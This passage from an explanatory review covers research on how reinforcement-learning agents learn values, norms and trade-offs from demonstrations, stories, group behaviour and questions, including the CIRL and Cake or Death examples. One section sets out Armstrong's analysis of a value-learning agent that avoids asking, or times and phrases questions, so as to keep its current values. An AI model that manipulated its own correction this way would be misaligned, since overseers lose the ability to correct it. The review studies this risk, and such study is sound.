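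In the first test, an agent has 75 steps in a burning room with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. Its task reward is 0.1 for each step at the extinguisher. The researchers supplied 50 demonstrations of rescuing people, then used a program to answer the agent's questions. The program always chose the run that saved more people and used firefighting only to break ties. The researchers compared MORAL with a method that learns a single reward from comparisons alone.

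| Method | Comparisons | People saved, out of 6 | Firefighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.08 |
| Comparisons alone | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.32 |

MORAL did better at firefighting partly because it had the task reward and the demonstrations, while the other method had to learn about both aims from comparisons. Still, the experiment shows that 25 questions can be enough when the agent already has the rewards and only needs to learn how to balance them. After ten questions, MORAL was already saving everyone consistently, but it spent less time on the fire.

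In the second test, an agent has 50 steps to deliver packages on a larger grid, which also contains people who need help, dirty tiles and vases that break if the agent steps on them. This time the demonstrators disagree, with one helping people and the other cleaning, but both avoid the vases. With 25 questions for each set of priorities, MORAL learned policies that mostly matched the requested balance of delivering, helping and cleaning. None of the questions concerned the vases, but the agent still avoided them with suitable priorities. It broke more of them when delivery had a larger weight.

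Peschl and colleagues then removed the delivery reward and answered every question in favour of breaking more vases. The number of broken vases still fell. Both learned rewards penalise breaking vases, so no combination of them with non-negative weights can reward it.

They present this as protection against malicious users, and acknowledge that it works only if every demonstrator behaves safely. The same arithmetic also prevents the correction of faults that all the demonstrators share. If both had carelessly broken vases, and the method had learned to reward this, no number of honest answers could have corrected it.

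MORAL was fairly robust to bad answers. Even when 30 per cent of the answers were random, choosing the questions carefully gave slightly better results than asking random questions and getting perfect answers. Agents trained from scratch on the learned rewards performed worse, which suggests that the rewards were partly tied to the policies learned alongside them.

MORAL also requires each recording to be labelled with its demonstrator. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. Their algorithm sorts unlabelled recordings into groups with similar preferences while looking for constraints that hold across all the groups. They tested it on 20 journeys across a small grid, ten by a simulated traveller that likes grass and ten by one that likes rocks, with both forbidden to enter water.

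The algorithm correctly identified the water as forbidden, but it also prohibited some ordinary squares that neither traveller had visited. Ethics shaping is less prone to this error because its formula makes every action equally likely in a state with no data, so it normally adds no penalty or bonus there. A hospital robot that treated every unvisited corridor as forbidden might be safe, but it could refuse to go where someone needs it.

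### Norms from children's stories

Demonstrations can show tasks other than the agent's own, and they can be written descriptions instead of recordings of behaviour. *Goofus & Gallant* is an American comic strip that teaches children manners. Goofus behaves badly and Gallant behaves well, so each sentence about them comes with a moral label. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) used these sentences to train a language model to classify descriptions of behaviour as normative (in line with social expectations) or non-normative. The model was about 90 per cent accurate on the comic, and 83 and 85 per cent accurate on two other collections of text without further training.

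Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used the classifier to guide agents in three text-based games. Crowd workers described each possible action in a sentence, and the classifier scored the sentence. The researchers tried three ways of using two scores, N for normative and M for non-normative:

- **GG-pos** multiplies the task reward by N.
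- **GG-mix** multiplies the task reward by N − M, which can turn a reward into a penalty.
- **GG-shaped** leaves the reward alone and multiplies the policy's own score for each action by N − M, just before the agent chooses.

| Game | Conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | None: the agent can prepare for a match without misbehaving | GG-pos and GG-shaped chose "normative" actions about 40% of the time |
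| Superhero | The violent way to stop a bank robbery is shorter than the peaceful one | GG-pos and GG-mix almost always chose the peaceful way, GG-shaped more often than not |
| Clerk | Helping a customer costs the agent a reward for stamping a form | Only GG-shaped helped substantially, and its task score fell to about 40% of the best observed |

An agent trained on the task reward alone chose the violent route and did not help customers. GG-pos and GG-mix probably failed in the Clerk game because they multiply the task reward by a score, and helping a customer earns a task reward of zero. GG-shaped avoids this because it acts on the agent's choice of action instead of the reward. But its formula works as intended only when the policy's own score is positive, since a negative score multiplied by a negative verdict makes a bad action more attractive.

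The Playground result is weaker than it looks because of how Al Nahian and colleagues defined "normative" actions. They counted any action that was neither on the shortest path to finishing the task nor a cause of failure, which, taken literally, includes annoying a teammate.

The classifier did not separate good from bad actions well either. Its average scores for "annoy teammates" were 0.345 normative and 0.218 non-normative, close to the 0.363 and 0.200 for "help teammates". It rated "go south" as more non-normative than normative. In the Superhero game, the researchers compared three sets of descriptions of the same actions. The GG-mix agent strongly preferred peaceful actions with two sets, but mixed peaceful and violent actions with the third, which the classifier partly misclassified.

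*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) later improved the data, releasing 1,387 texts from the comic. A classifier reached 94 per cent accuracy on them, compared with 62 per cent for a model that detects only positive or negative sentiment, so the classifier had learned more than tone.

They also tried to label the principle behind each action, such as being responsible. Crowd workers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers therefore had the language model GPT-4o choose two principles for each action. In a check of 100 examples, reviewers accepted at least one of the two 93 per cent of the time. Learning the principle was much harder than learning whether an action was wrong, and a classifier trained on these labels identified the main principle in 53 per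 cent of cases. The researchers did not train agents on the new data, so it is unclear whether the better classifier would have corrected the mistakes in the Superhero game.

### Norms that may bend and norms that may not

In all four early designs, either a large enough task reward can outweigh a learned norm, or a designer has to find a weight that prevents this. Examples also rarely show which norms are serious. A driver who has never seen anyone pull out in front of a lorry or accelerate sharply can't tell from those examples alone which is worse.

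In *HAVA*, Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) write the serious norms by hand and learn the others from data. If the agent chooses an action that breaks a hand-written norm, the system carries out the closest permitted action instead. If the agent breaks a learned norm, it loses reputation, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its positive task rewards. Lower reputation also increases its penalties. Reputation falls at once and recovers gradually, at a rate the designer sets.

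They illustrate this with a grid where the agent earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The agent has also learned a norm of keeping off the lawn. The table shows the total discounted reward for three routes.

| Steps to regain full reputation | Across the lawn | Partly on the lawn | Around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
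| 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

If reputation returns within four steps, the agent crosses the lawn and collects nearly all of its reward at the goal. If it takes five steps, the agent arrives with a reputation of 0.26 and the reward at the goal is 26 instead of 100, so it gets more by cutting across a corner of the lawn. If it takes nine, the agent walks around the lawn. The reward for the considerate route never changes, so a designer can slow the recovery until that route gives the most reward. But the right speed depends on the length of the journey, just as the ethical weight in the civility game depended on the layout of the grid.

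Varys and colleagues then trained an agent to drive through a simulated road junction. The written rules covered the speed limit, priority and collisions. The learned norms covered how quickly drivers normally speed up and slow down. They came from simulated drivers who took about 22 seconds to cross. An agent with only the written rules took about 15 seconds, accelerating aggressively to avoid stopping. An agent with only the learned norms accelerated more gently but pulled out without giving way, and took about 16 seconds. An agent with both, and a slow enough recovery, waited its turn and took about 22 seconds.

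Varys and colleagues blame the second agent's dangerous driving on its inability to tell serious norms from minor ones. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the simulator physically prevented the other two agents from breaking the safety rules but let the second agent break them. It does support having people write down the few norms that an agent must never break and leaving the agent to learn the many that nobody has written. The agent still treats any legal behaviour in its data as acceptable, however antisocial, so it would learn to cut in at a junction if enough of the recorded drivers did.

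## Whose values does the agent learn?

When a program supplies the demonstrations, as in the Pac-Man experiment, the agent learns the norms of whoever wrote the program. With human demonstrators, what it learns depends on whom the researchers recruit. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) trained separate agents on the gameplay of two groups of Americans in the same game.

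Rajesh Rao and his team argue that cultures disagree about right and wrong, so no single moral code would suit every AI system. Rao, the senior author, said in a University of Washington news release that people shouldn't "hard code a universal set of values into AI systems". His team wanted an agent to learn values by watching a community, as a child does.

### Sharing onions in an unequal kitchen

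The researchers used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs work in separate kitchens. Each chef has 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as possible. A soup takes three onions and earns 10 points. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the one on the right has to walk much further for them. The left-hand chef can help by putting an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but loses time doing it. Participants first played the left-hand chef. They did not know that the other chef was a bot. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

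The 300 participants were adults living in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The researchers expected Latino players to share more, because earlier studies had described Latino culture as more collectivist. In the first round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White players shared 0.14.

A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001). But players within each group differed much more than the groups did, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. Based on the published test statistic, a player's group accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in sharing.

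In the second round, players moved to the worse kitchen. Half played with a bot that gave them onions, and half with a bot that never did. They then went back to the better kitchen for a third round. Players who had received help shared roughly twice as many onions per soup as in the first round, while the other players' sharing hardly changed.

### From onions to reward functions

Oliveira and colleagues cut the first round into 2,958 short recordings. Each begins when a player picks up an onion and ends when the player puts it down, either in their own pot or on the bridge. Players chose the bridge in 476 recordings. They described each moment with 18 numbers, which encode where the player is standing, which way the player is facing, and whether there is an onion in the pot, on the bridge or in either chef's hands. Oliveira and colleagues used the neural-network version of maximum entropy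 inverse reinforcement learning, which adjusts the reward function until a policy trained on it reaches each state about as often as the players did.

The researchers trained one agent on each group's recordings. For comparison, they also trained one agent only on recordings in which players shared and another only on recordings in which players kept the onion.

To compare the learned reward functions, they calculated a sharing ratio for each one. They took recorded paths for sharing an onion and for cooking with it, rescaled the learned reward at each step to lie between 0 and 1, and averaged it along each path. The ratio is the average for sharing divided by the average for cooking. Even the agent that had seen no sharing has a ratio above 0, because features such as holding an onion occur on both paths.

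The ratio was higher for the agent trained on Latino players than for the one trained on White players, and both ratios fell between those of the two comparison agents. This shows that the reward functions differ in the expected direction, but the ratio doesn't measure how many onions an agent gives away.

Both groups' reward functions put a high value on onions in the player's own pot. If that value is set at 1, the value of the other chef having an onion is 0.27 for Latino players and 0.08 for White players. The first figure is more than three times the second, but Latino players shared only 1.7 times as many onions per soup as White players, so the learned values are a poor measure of how much more generous they were.

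### New kitchens and a new task

The researchers applied the same reward functions, without further training, to six new kitchen layouts. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. The agent trained on Latino players had the higher sharing ratio in all six.

A more ambitious test used money instead of onions. At each of 100 steps, the agent either keeps its savings or gives one unit to a poorer agent. Each loses 1 or 2 units per step to expenses. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the learning agent earns 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer one earns 2. Together they earn an average of 1.5 units per step and spend 2.4, so there is not enough for both.

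The researchers reused the value of "other agent has onion" for the other agent having money, and the value of "onions in pot" for having money oneself. They added a penalty of 1 for running out of money, then trained the agents with Q-learning. The agent with the Latino players' values donated more often. Both agents tended to give more when they had plenty and the other agent had run out.

The University of Washington release presents this as a test of whether the agents had learned "a general set of values for altruism", but the result was close to inevitable because the two agents differed only in their reward for another agent having money (0.27 or 0.08). If training works, the agent with the larger reward will keep the other agent supplied with money for at least as much of the time. The harder step was recognising that a unit of money for a poor agent is like an onion for a disadvantaged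 chef. The researchers acknowledge that they made this connection by hand, and they leave it to future work to have an agent learn such general features.

Oliveira and colleagues also did not ask any people to do the donation task, so nobody knows whether the Latino participants would have given more. They accept that the agent is "culturally misaligned" if those participants would not have. They cite an experiment in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the researcher framed it in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving. Generosity in one setting may therefore be a poor predictor of generosity in another, even within one culture.

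### Does a group's average describe its values?

The groups differed statistically significantly only in the first round, the one the agents learned from. One minute with a helpful partner roughly doubled people's sharing. The figures 0.14 and 0.24 therefore describe how people treated a stranger who had not yet had a chance to help them, rather than a fixed level of altruism.

The groups differed in more than culture. Women made up 78 per cent of the White group but 52 per cent of the Latino group, and men shared more than women. Oliveira and colleagues estimated that gender had twice the effect of cultural group. If the two effects simply add up, the mix of men and women would explain a third or more of the gap in sharing between the groups. The researchers controlled for gender, age and politics and found that Latino players still shared significantly more. But they trained the agents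 on the raw recordings, so each agent learned from its group's mix of men and women as well as from its culture.

The stakes were also low, since most participants received two dollars for about ten minutes, however many soups they delivered. The researchers suggest that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups, and that paying people per soup could change that difference.

Even a perfect measurement of average sharing would not show what people think is right. A player who kept every onion may believe in sharing but have missed the call for help, or may have thought the game was a contest. The study did not ask about beliefs or intentions, and the researchers list this among its limits. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, proposed that an agent should acquire a community's "moral, ethical, and cultural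 codes". The published version more cautiously describes its agents as reflecting each group's average behaviour.

Oliveira and colleagues point out that their method does more than imitate an average, because a reward function can apply to situations that nobody demonstrated. But a reward function learned from pooled behaviour still reflects the group's average in each new situation, including for members who behave quite differently.

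### What a value means and how much it matters

Dividing people by ethnicity before training assumes that their values differ by ethnicity. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead learn a value system for each individual. They recognise that people may give a value different weights or mean different things by it. For example, some people take fairness to mean balanced give and take, while others take it to mean an equal workload.

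The method separates the grounding of values from a person's value system. The grounding of a value is its meaning in a particular setting, expressed as a function that scores each option. A person's value system is the set of weights they give these scores.

They illustrate this with two routes for a car journey. The city-centre route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4. The driver takes the motorway, even though it is less efficient and efficiency is the driver's main concern.

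The example also shows why the weights can't be interpreted without the grounding. If someone measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would become −1.0 and −0.6. The same weights would give −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the motorway, so the driver would switch to the city route.

People decide which values are relevant before any learning starts. For each value, experts then compare pairs of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and say how much better one serves the value than the other. The algorithm learns the groundings from these comparisons, then adjusts each agent's weights until the resulting policy takes each action in each state about as often as the agent does.

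The experts have to say how much better one option is than another, because a ranking alone would not show how far a gain on one value can make up for a loss on another. If their figures are exact and a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, each learned reward function gives totals that differ from the true ones only by a constant.

In the simulated fire, the learned value systems predicted with more than 99 per cent accuracy which of two randomly chosen runs each firefighter would prefer. The setting has 1,200 states, but the values conflict fairly little. Over 50 actions, a firefighter who cared only about saving lives averaged 3.50 for that value and 4.25 for professionalism, while one who cared only about professionalism averaged 2.92 for saving lives and 4.91 for professionalism. Each therefore scored more than 80 per cent as high as the other on the value it ignored.

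The Shanghai simulation has 714 road segments and three values, measured by fuel use, travel time and a comfort cost that rises with speed. The algorithm could match the drivers' routes and still learn the wrong weights. In the worst case, it wrongly assigned a driver a weight of 0.15 on sustainability, but even for that driver the learned weights ranked 95 per cent of random pairs of routes correctly. This error would be tolerable in a navigation system, but it would mislead a city council that used the weights to find out how many drivers care about the environment.

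Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone shares roughly the same grounding. They think this is reasonable in fields such as medicine, where people largely agree on what autonomy or beneficence means. But the assumption may fail, as they acknowledge, in multicultural societies, where it matters most whose values an agent learns.

### Finding groups in a society

Separate weights for every individual are hard to use when a system serves thousands of people. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) instead learn weights for a small number of groups. Their algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, then adjusts each group's weights to fit its members, and repeats both steps. It also makes occasional random changes to avoid settling on a poor grouping.

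The researchers used data from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, each of whom chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval.

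| Group | Travellers | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices that the weights fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 388 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 80.7% |
| Comfort-minded | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time-minded | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost-minded | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The single value system gives no weight to time or money, although about a third of the travellers seem to care mainly about one or the other. With three groups, the weights fit 84.5 per cent of choices overall. The groups also differ in plausible ways on traits that the algorithm had no information about. Business travellers make up 23 per cent of the time-minded group but 9 per cent of the sample. The cost-minded group has lower incomes, fewer cars and twice the usual share of people on shopping trips.

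These weights should not be taken too literally. In 28 per cent of cases, one route had fewer changes and the other a shorter interval, and the researchers did not specify which was more comfortable. They suspect that the network's comfort rankings in these cases were fitted to explain other choices, so some of what is labelled comfort in the table may be something else.

The number of groups was also partly the researchers' choice. Two groups scored best on their formula for balancing accuracy against distinctness, but fitted only 81.5 per cent of choices, so the researchers preferred three. A single reward function with no named values fitted about 96 per cent without dividing the travellers. The researchers rejected it because it gave no information about time, cost or comfort, but its accuracy suggests that some of the apparent disagreement between groups comes from forcing everyone's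 preferences into a weighted sum of three values.

The algorithm learns the groundings and weights together, because a grounding can match every comparison on each value and still leave no weights that explain a person's choices. Suppose trip A scores 1 for speed and 0 for comfort, trip B scores 0 for speed and 1 for comfort, and a traveller prefers A to B and B to C. If C scores 0.3 for both, weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for comfort produce this order. If C scores 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for comfort, it still ranks between A and B on each value, but no weights produce the order, because anyone who prefers A to B must give speed more weight and will then prefer C to B. When the researchers learned the groundings first and the weights afterwards, the single value system fitted only 75 per cent of choices.

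*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of actions and trains a policy for each group. The algorithm first learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Its policies then act, and people compare the results, both on each value and overall. This last stage proved essential in a version of the firefighter simulation. A method without it fitted 91.5 per cent of new comparisons, but its policies scored 0 on a measure of how well they covered the best trade-offs. Policies trained on the true rewards scored 40.5, and those from the full method scored about 39.

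The full method fitted 96.8 per cent of comparisons, but usually found four groups where the researchers had created five. In a driving simulation with 14 different value systems, it found between four and six groups and fitted 90.8 per cent. Some simulated people therefore got a policy based on somebody else's priorities. This may hardly matter for people whose values are similar to others', but it matters more for a small group with unusual values, and a high average fit would not reveal the problem.

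### Who should be the teacher?

With these methods, someone still has to decide who supplies each kind of judgement. Designers, users, experts and the public could all teach the agent, and each is better placed to teach some things than others.

| Teacher | What they can best supply | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The list of values and the limits that an agent must not cross | A few people decide for everyone |
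| User | The weights in decisions that mainly affect the user | Other people bear the cost |
| Expert | What a value means in a specialised setting | Experts also impose their own priorities |
| Public | Norms for shared places and services | The agent learns common prejudices |

In MedEthEx, the same ethicist did two of these jobs, scoring the duties and deciding which should prevail. A doctor may know better than a patient how much an operation would help, but that doesn't give the doctor authority over how the patient weighs health against independence. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide the work more sensibly. Experts explain what each value means, and the weights come from each person's behaviour.

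Users are less suitable teachers when their choices affect others. In the cooking game, for example, the agents learned only from the first round, when every recorded player had the better kitchen. The same people had the worse kitchen in the second round, but the researchers did not train the agents on those recordings. They also did not ask how much help a chef in the worse kitchen could fairly expect. The learned reward functions therefore reflect what the better-off player was willing to give.

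Learning from the public includes more people, but communities can have values that an agent should not learn. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could acquire a group's stereotypes and prejudices. They suggest filters that check what the agent learns from and what it does, and that block discrimination or breaches of the law. These filters are a reasonable safeguard, but somebody has to write them, which imposes a top-down rule on the community's values. Rao's objection to hard-coding a universal set of values may still hold, but the proposal relies on hard-coding some local ones.

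Rao also suggests that a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before releasing it there. Researchers had already tried this with language models. The company would then have to decide who represents the culture. Latino players in the cooking game differed so much that an agent trained on their average would represent many of them poorly.

### What averaging does to disagreement

Pooling people's behaviour can hide that they disagree. In the park, 80 per cent of people walked round the flower bed, and the exponential formula turned this into a preference of 1.39 units for the longer route. That calculation treats the crowd as one inconsistent person. If four in five people always go round and the fifth always cuts across, each person is consistent, and 1.39 units is not the strength of anyone's preference.

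Averaging individual weights avoids this mistake but can still leave a minority with nothing. Suppose a hospital robot brings supper to ten patients and can deliver it in three ways. Seven patients give company a weight of 0.8 and privacy 0.2. The other three give company 0.1 and privacy 0.9. The average weights are 0.59 for company and 0.41 for privacy.

| Delivery | Company | Privacy | Score for the seven | Score for the three | Score with average weights |
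|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and chat | 10 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 5.9 |
| Leave the tray quietly | 0 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 4.1 |
| Say a few words | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

With the average weights, the robot stays and chats with everyone, including the three patients who want to be left alone. The average weight on privacy is 0.41, but the robot behaves exactly as it would if these patients' preferences had been left out of the average.

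Other rules give different results. If the robot had to use one kind of delivery for everyone and make the worst-off patient as well off as possible, it would say a few words to each patient. This raises the score of the three from 1 to 4 but halves that of the seven. Alternating between chatting and leaving the tray would give every patient an average of 5. A separate policy for each group is best, with scores of 8 for the seven and 9 for the three.

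Separate policies work here because one patient's supper does not affect another's. They would not help the robot decide when to clean a corridor that all the patients share. For shared decisions, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a method by Lera-Leri and colleagues (2024) that combines many value systems into one, with settings that range from the greatest total benefit to the greatest fairness. A person has to choose the setting, because demonstrations of how patients like their supper do not determine which one is right. An agent that is unsure which moral theory is correct faces a similar choice about how to combine the theories' verdicts.

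Averaging causes a different problem when people disagree about what a value means. Suppose two nurses have to divide an hour between two patients, one of whom is much sicker. One nurse thinks that 30 minutes each is fairest, then 40 and 20, then 50 and 10. The other ranks them in the opposite order because the sicker patient needs more time. If both compare every pair of options, each comparison ends in a tie. A learner that pools their answers will rate all three divisions as equally fair, which neither nurse believes. The measure of agreement that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use would reveal this problem, because no ranking of the three could match more than half of the nurses' answers, but it would not determine which nurse's idea of fairness the hospital's robot should use.

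## What should an agent do while it is unsure what is right?

An agent that learns its values has to act before it has finished learning them. It can assign each candidate reward function or moral theory a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that the candidate is the right one. Its designers then have to decide how these credences should guide its actions, and when it should stop and ask.

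### Why a learning agent might avoid asking

Learning values differs from learning facts because the agent's existing values affect how it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) showed that this can give the agent a reason to manipulate the learning process. If it can predict that a question will change its values, it may not ask. It might also ask when the respondent is tired, or phrase the question to get the answer that suits its current values.

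Armstrong illustrates this with "Cake or Death", a problem named after a comedy sketch. An agent considers two utility functions equally likely to be right, one that awards a point for each cake and one that awards a point for each death. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can ask which function is right before choosing.

If the agent doesn't ask, baking is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and killing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it kills. If it asks, it will end up baking half the time and killing half the time. A badly designed agent judges both outcomes by its current values, which are split evenly between baking and killing. It counts the cake as 0.5 and the deaths as 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. Killing without asking is worth 1.5, so it does that instead.

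The mistake is to use the agent's current values to judge what it will do after it has learned better. If it learns that baking is right, the cake should count as 1. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

This correction leaves a subtler version of the problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking will lead it to bake, which is worth 1. But until it hears the answer, it still considers baking and killing equally likely to be right, so killing is still worth 1.5 and it prefers not to ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or kill one person, it would actively seek confirmation that baking is right.

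Armstrong's remedy is a rule called conservation of expected ethics, under which no action may change the average credence that the agent expects to have in a utility function. An agent that is certain to be told "cake" must therefore already believe that cake is right. The rule must also hold given any particular fact. Otherwise it would permit a message such as "the right option is the harder one", which leaves the average credence in cake and in death unchanged but still lowers the score the agent expects.

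Armstrong was unsure how to build an agent that obeys this rule, so the paper also offers a cruder design. When the agent's utility function changes, the agent receives a fixed compensation that exactly cancels the gain or loss it would expect from the change. It then has no reason to resist or seek new values. Before the change, however, it will sacrifice anything it is about to value for a tiny gain by its present standards.

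### Treating the right answer as a hidden fact

In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) replied with a model in which the agent's goal never changes. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden state includes the true ethical utility function, so the agent has to form beliefs about that function from observations. The agent's goal is to score well on the function, whatever it turns out to be, so avoiding information doesn't make the goal easier to reach.

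| Policy | If baking is right | If killing is right | Average with even belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is right | 1 | 3 | 2 |

This model also handles the subtler version. The answer depends on the hidden state, so an agent that is sure it will hear "cake" from a truthful companion must already be sure that baking is right. This reasoning relies on the companion being truthful. If the companion gives the right answer with probability p, asking is worth 2p, which exceeds the 1.5 expected from killing only when p is above 0.75. Below that, the agent would do better to ignore the answer and kill.

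In the model, killing can be right. Knoks and Slavkovik can't tell whether Abel and colleagues meant this as a mere possibility in the agent's beliefs or as a joke. Either way, the model implies that killing three people is the morally best action in the state where killing earns a reward of 3. Knoks and Slavkovik compare the model's agent to one that is unsure whether it is rational to eat nutritious food or to commit suicide, and sensibly asks before doing either.

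They also object that the agent's policy is moral only by accident, since the agent chose it to maximise expected reward. This seems too harsh, because the only reward in the example is the ethical one, and choosing the action with the best expected ethical result is a reasonable way to act when one doesn't know what is right.

The more practical worry is that the agent can come to hold any view that its designers gave some credence at the start. A single mistaken answer of "death" would make it kill. If it had no chance to ask, it would kill as soon as its credence in killing rose above a quarter, because three deaths count for more than one cake. Designers can prevent this, and surely should, by giving killing a credence of 0, but that is a top-down rule. They also have to use it sparingly, because no amount of evidence can raise a credence of 0, and they may wrongly dismiss a view that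 is correct.

### When is a question worth its cost?

Asking carries no penalty in Cake or Death, but it carries a penalty of 0.5 in a second example, Burning Room. A person sends a robot to fetch an object, and the robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. If the room is on fire, the short route destroys the robot 70 per cent of the time. The long route is safe for the robot, but the object has a 5 per cent chance of burning before the robot reaches it.

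The reward is 10 for delivering the object by the short route, 6 for delivering it by the long route, and -10 for losing it. The reward for losing the robot is -20 if the person cares more about the robot, and -5 otherwise.

Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire, but their own figures contradict this. They value the long route at 5.7, and the short route at 6.5 for a person who cares more about the object. If the robot considers both preferences equally likely and there is no discounting, asking is worth (5.7 + 6.5) / 2 − 0.5 = 5.6, slightly less than the 5.7 for taking the long route without asking.

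Some of the figures don't follow from the rewards either. The value of the long route should be 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 10 = 5.2, because 5.7 leaves out the penalty for losing the object. The figure of 6.5 is correct only if the object still reaches the person when the robot burns, while the paper's figure for a person who cares more about the robot, −11, is correct only if it doesn't. If the short route always delivers the object, the values are as follows.

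| Policy when there is a fire | Person cares more about the object | Person cares more about the robot | Average with even belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6.5 | −4.0 | 1.25 |
| Long route | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Ask, then choose | 6.0 | 4.7 | 5.35 |

Asking is now the best option, but only by 0.15. If the robot discounts what follows the question by more than about 2.6 per cent, the long route is best again. If the object burns whenever the robot does, the short route is worth −7.5 even to a person who cares more about the object. There is then no point in asking, because the robot should take the long route whatever the person says.

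The example therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Abel and colleagues draw. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does and the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. With the values in the table, this holds when the robot's credence that the person cares more about the object is between about 0.38 and 0.95.

Abel and colleagues regard this sensitivity to expected loss as a safeguard. Such an agent would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether they are wrong, because the expected loss would be too great. But the agent estimates that loss using its current credences, so it might go ahead if it thought the experiments were probably acceptable.

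The best policy is also hard to compute. No algorithm can find it for every partially observable problem that has no time limit, and even problems with a limit quickly become too large to solve exactly. Abel and colleagues therefore call for approximations with a guaranteed maximum error.

### Learning from a person who wants to teach

The companion in these examples is part of the environment and answers only when asked. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person is a second player who has their own reasons to help the agent learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. At each step, they see the state of the world, choose their actions and observe what the other did.

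The robot's goal is to maximise the person's reward, whatever that reward turns out to be. This avoids a problem in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to seek coffee for itself.

The person and the robot share a reward, so the person benefits from whatever the robot learns. In one example, they make paperclips and staples. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and can make two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. It initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and assumes that people do whatever is best for them at that moment.

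Take a person with θ = 0.49, who slightly prefers staples:

- **Doing what is best at that moment:** the person makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is somewhere below 0.5, so it works with the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to the person.
- **Teaching:** the person makes one of each, worth 1.00. The robot infers that the person values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

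The person gains 4.1 by giving up 0.02. The same is true for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55 except 0.5, where one of each is already a best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that behaving like an expert is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects expert behaviour.

The robot has a similar reason to ask. If it had seen nothing, it would make 50 of each, worth 50 on average. If it could first learn θ exactly, it would earn an average of 67.8, so a question that revealed θ would be worth asking if it reduced the reward by less than 17.8. The robot doesn't have to be programmed to be curious, because learning about θ helps it maximize the reward function it already has.

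Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a robot in a simulated grid, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot learned from demonstrations by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and then had to act alone from a random position. In an expert demonstration, the demonstrator went to the square with the most reward and stayed there. In an instructive one, the demonstrator also visited other good areas, even though this earned less reward. The robot performed better after instructive demonstrations, and the rewards it inferred were closer to the true ones.

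The robot learned best when it expected the person to be fairly consistent but not perfect. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfection, many different rewards explain the same path.

The "person" in these tests was a program that knew how the robot learned. Real people teach in a similar way, like the players who looped between safe tiles for a watching partner, but they may misjudge what the robot will infer. The best pair of strategies also assumes that the person and the robot have agreed on how to interpret each other, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is unrealistic.

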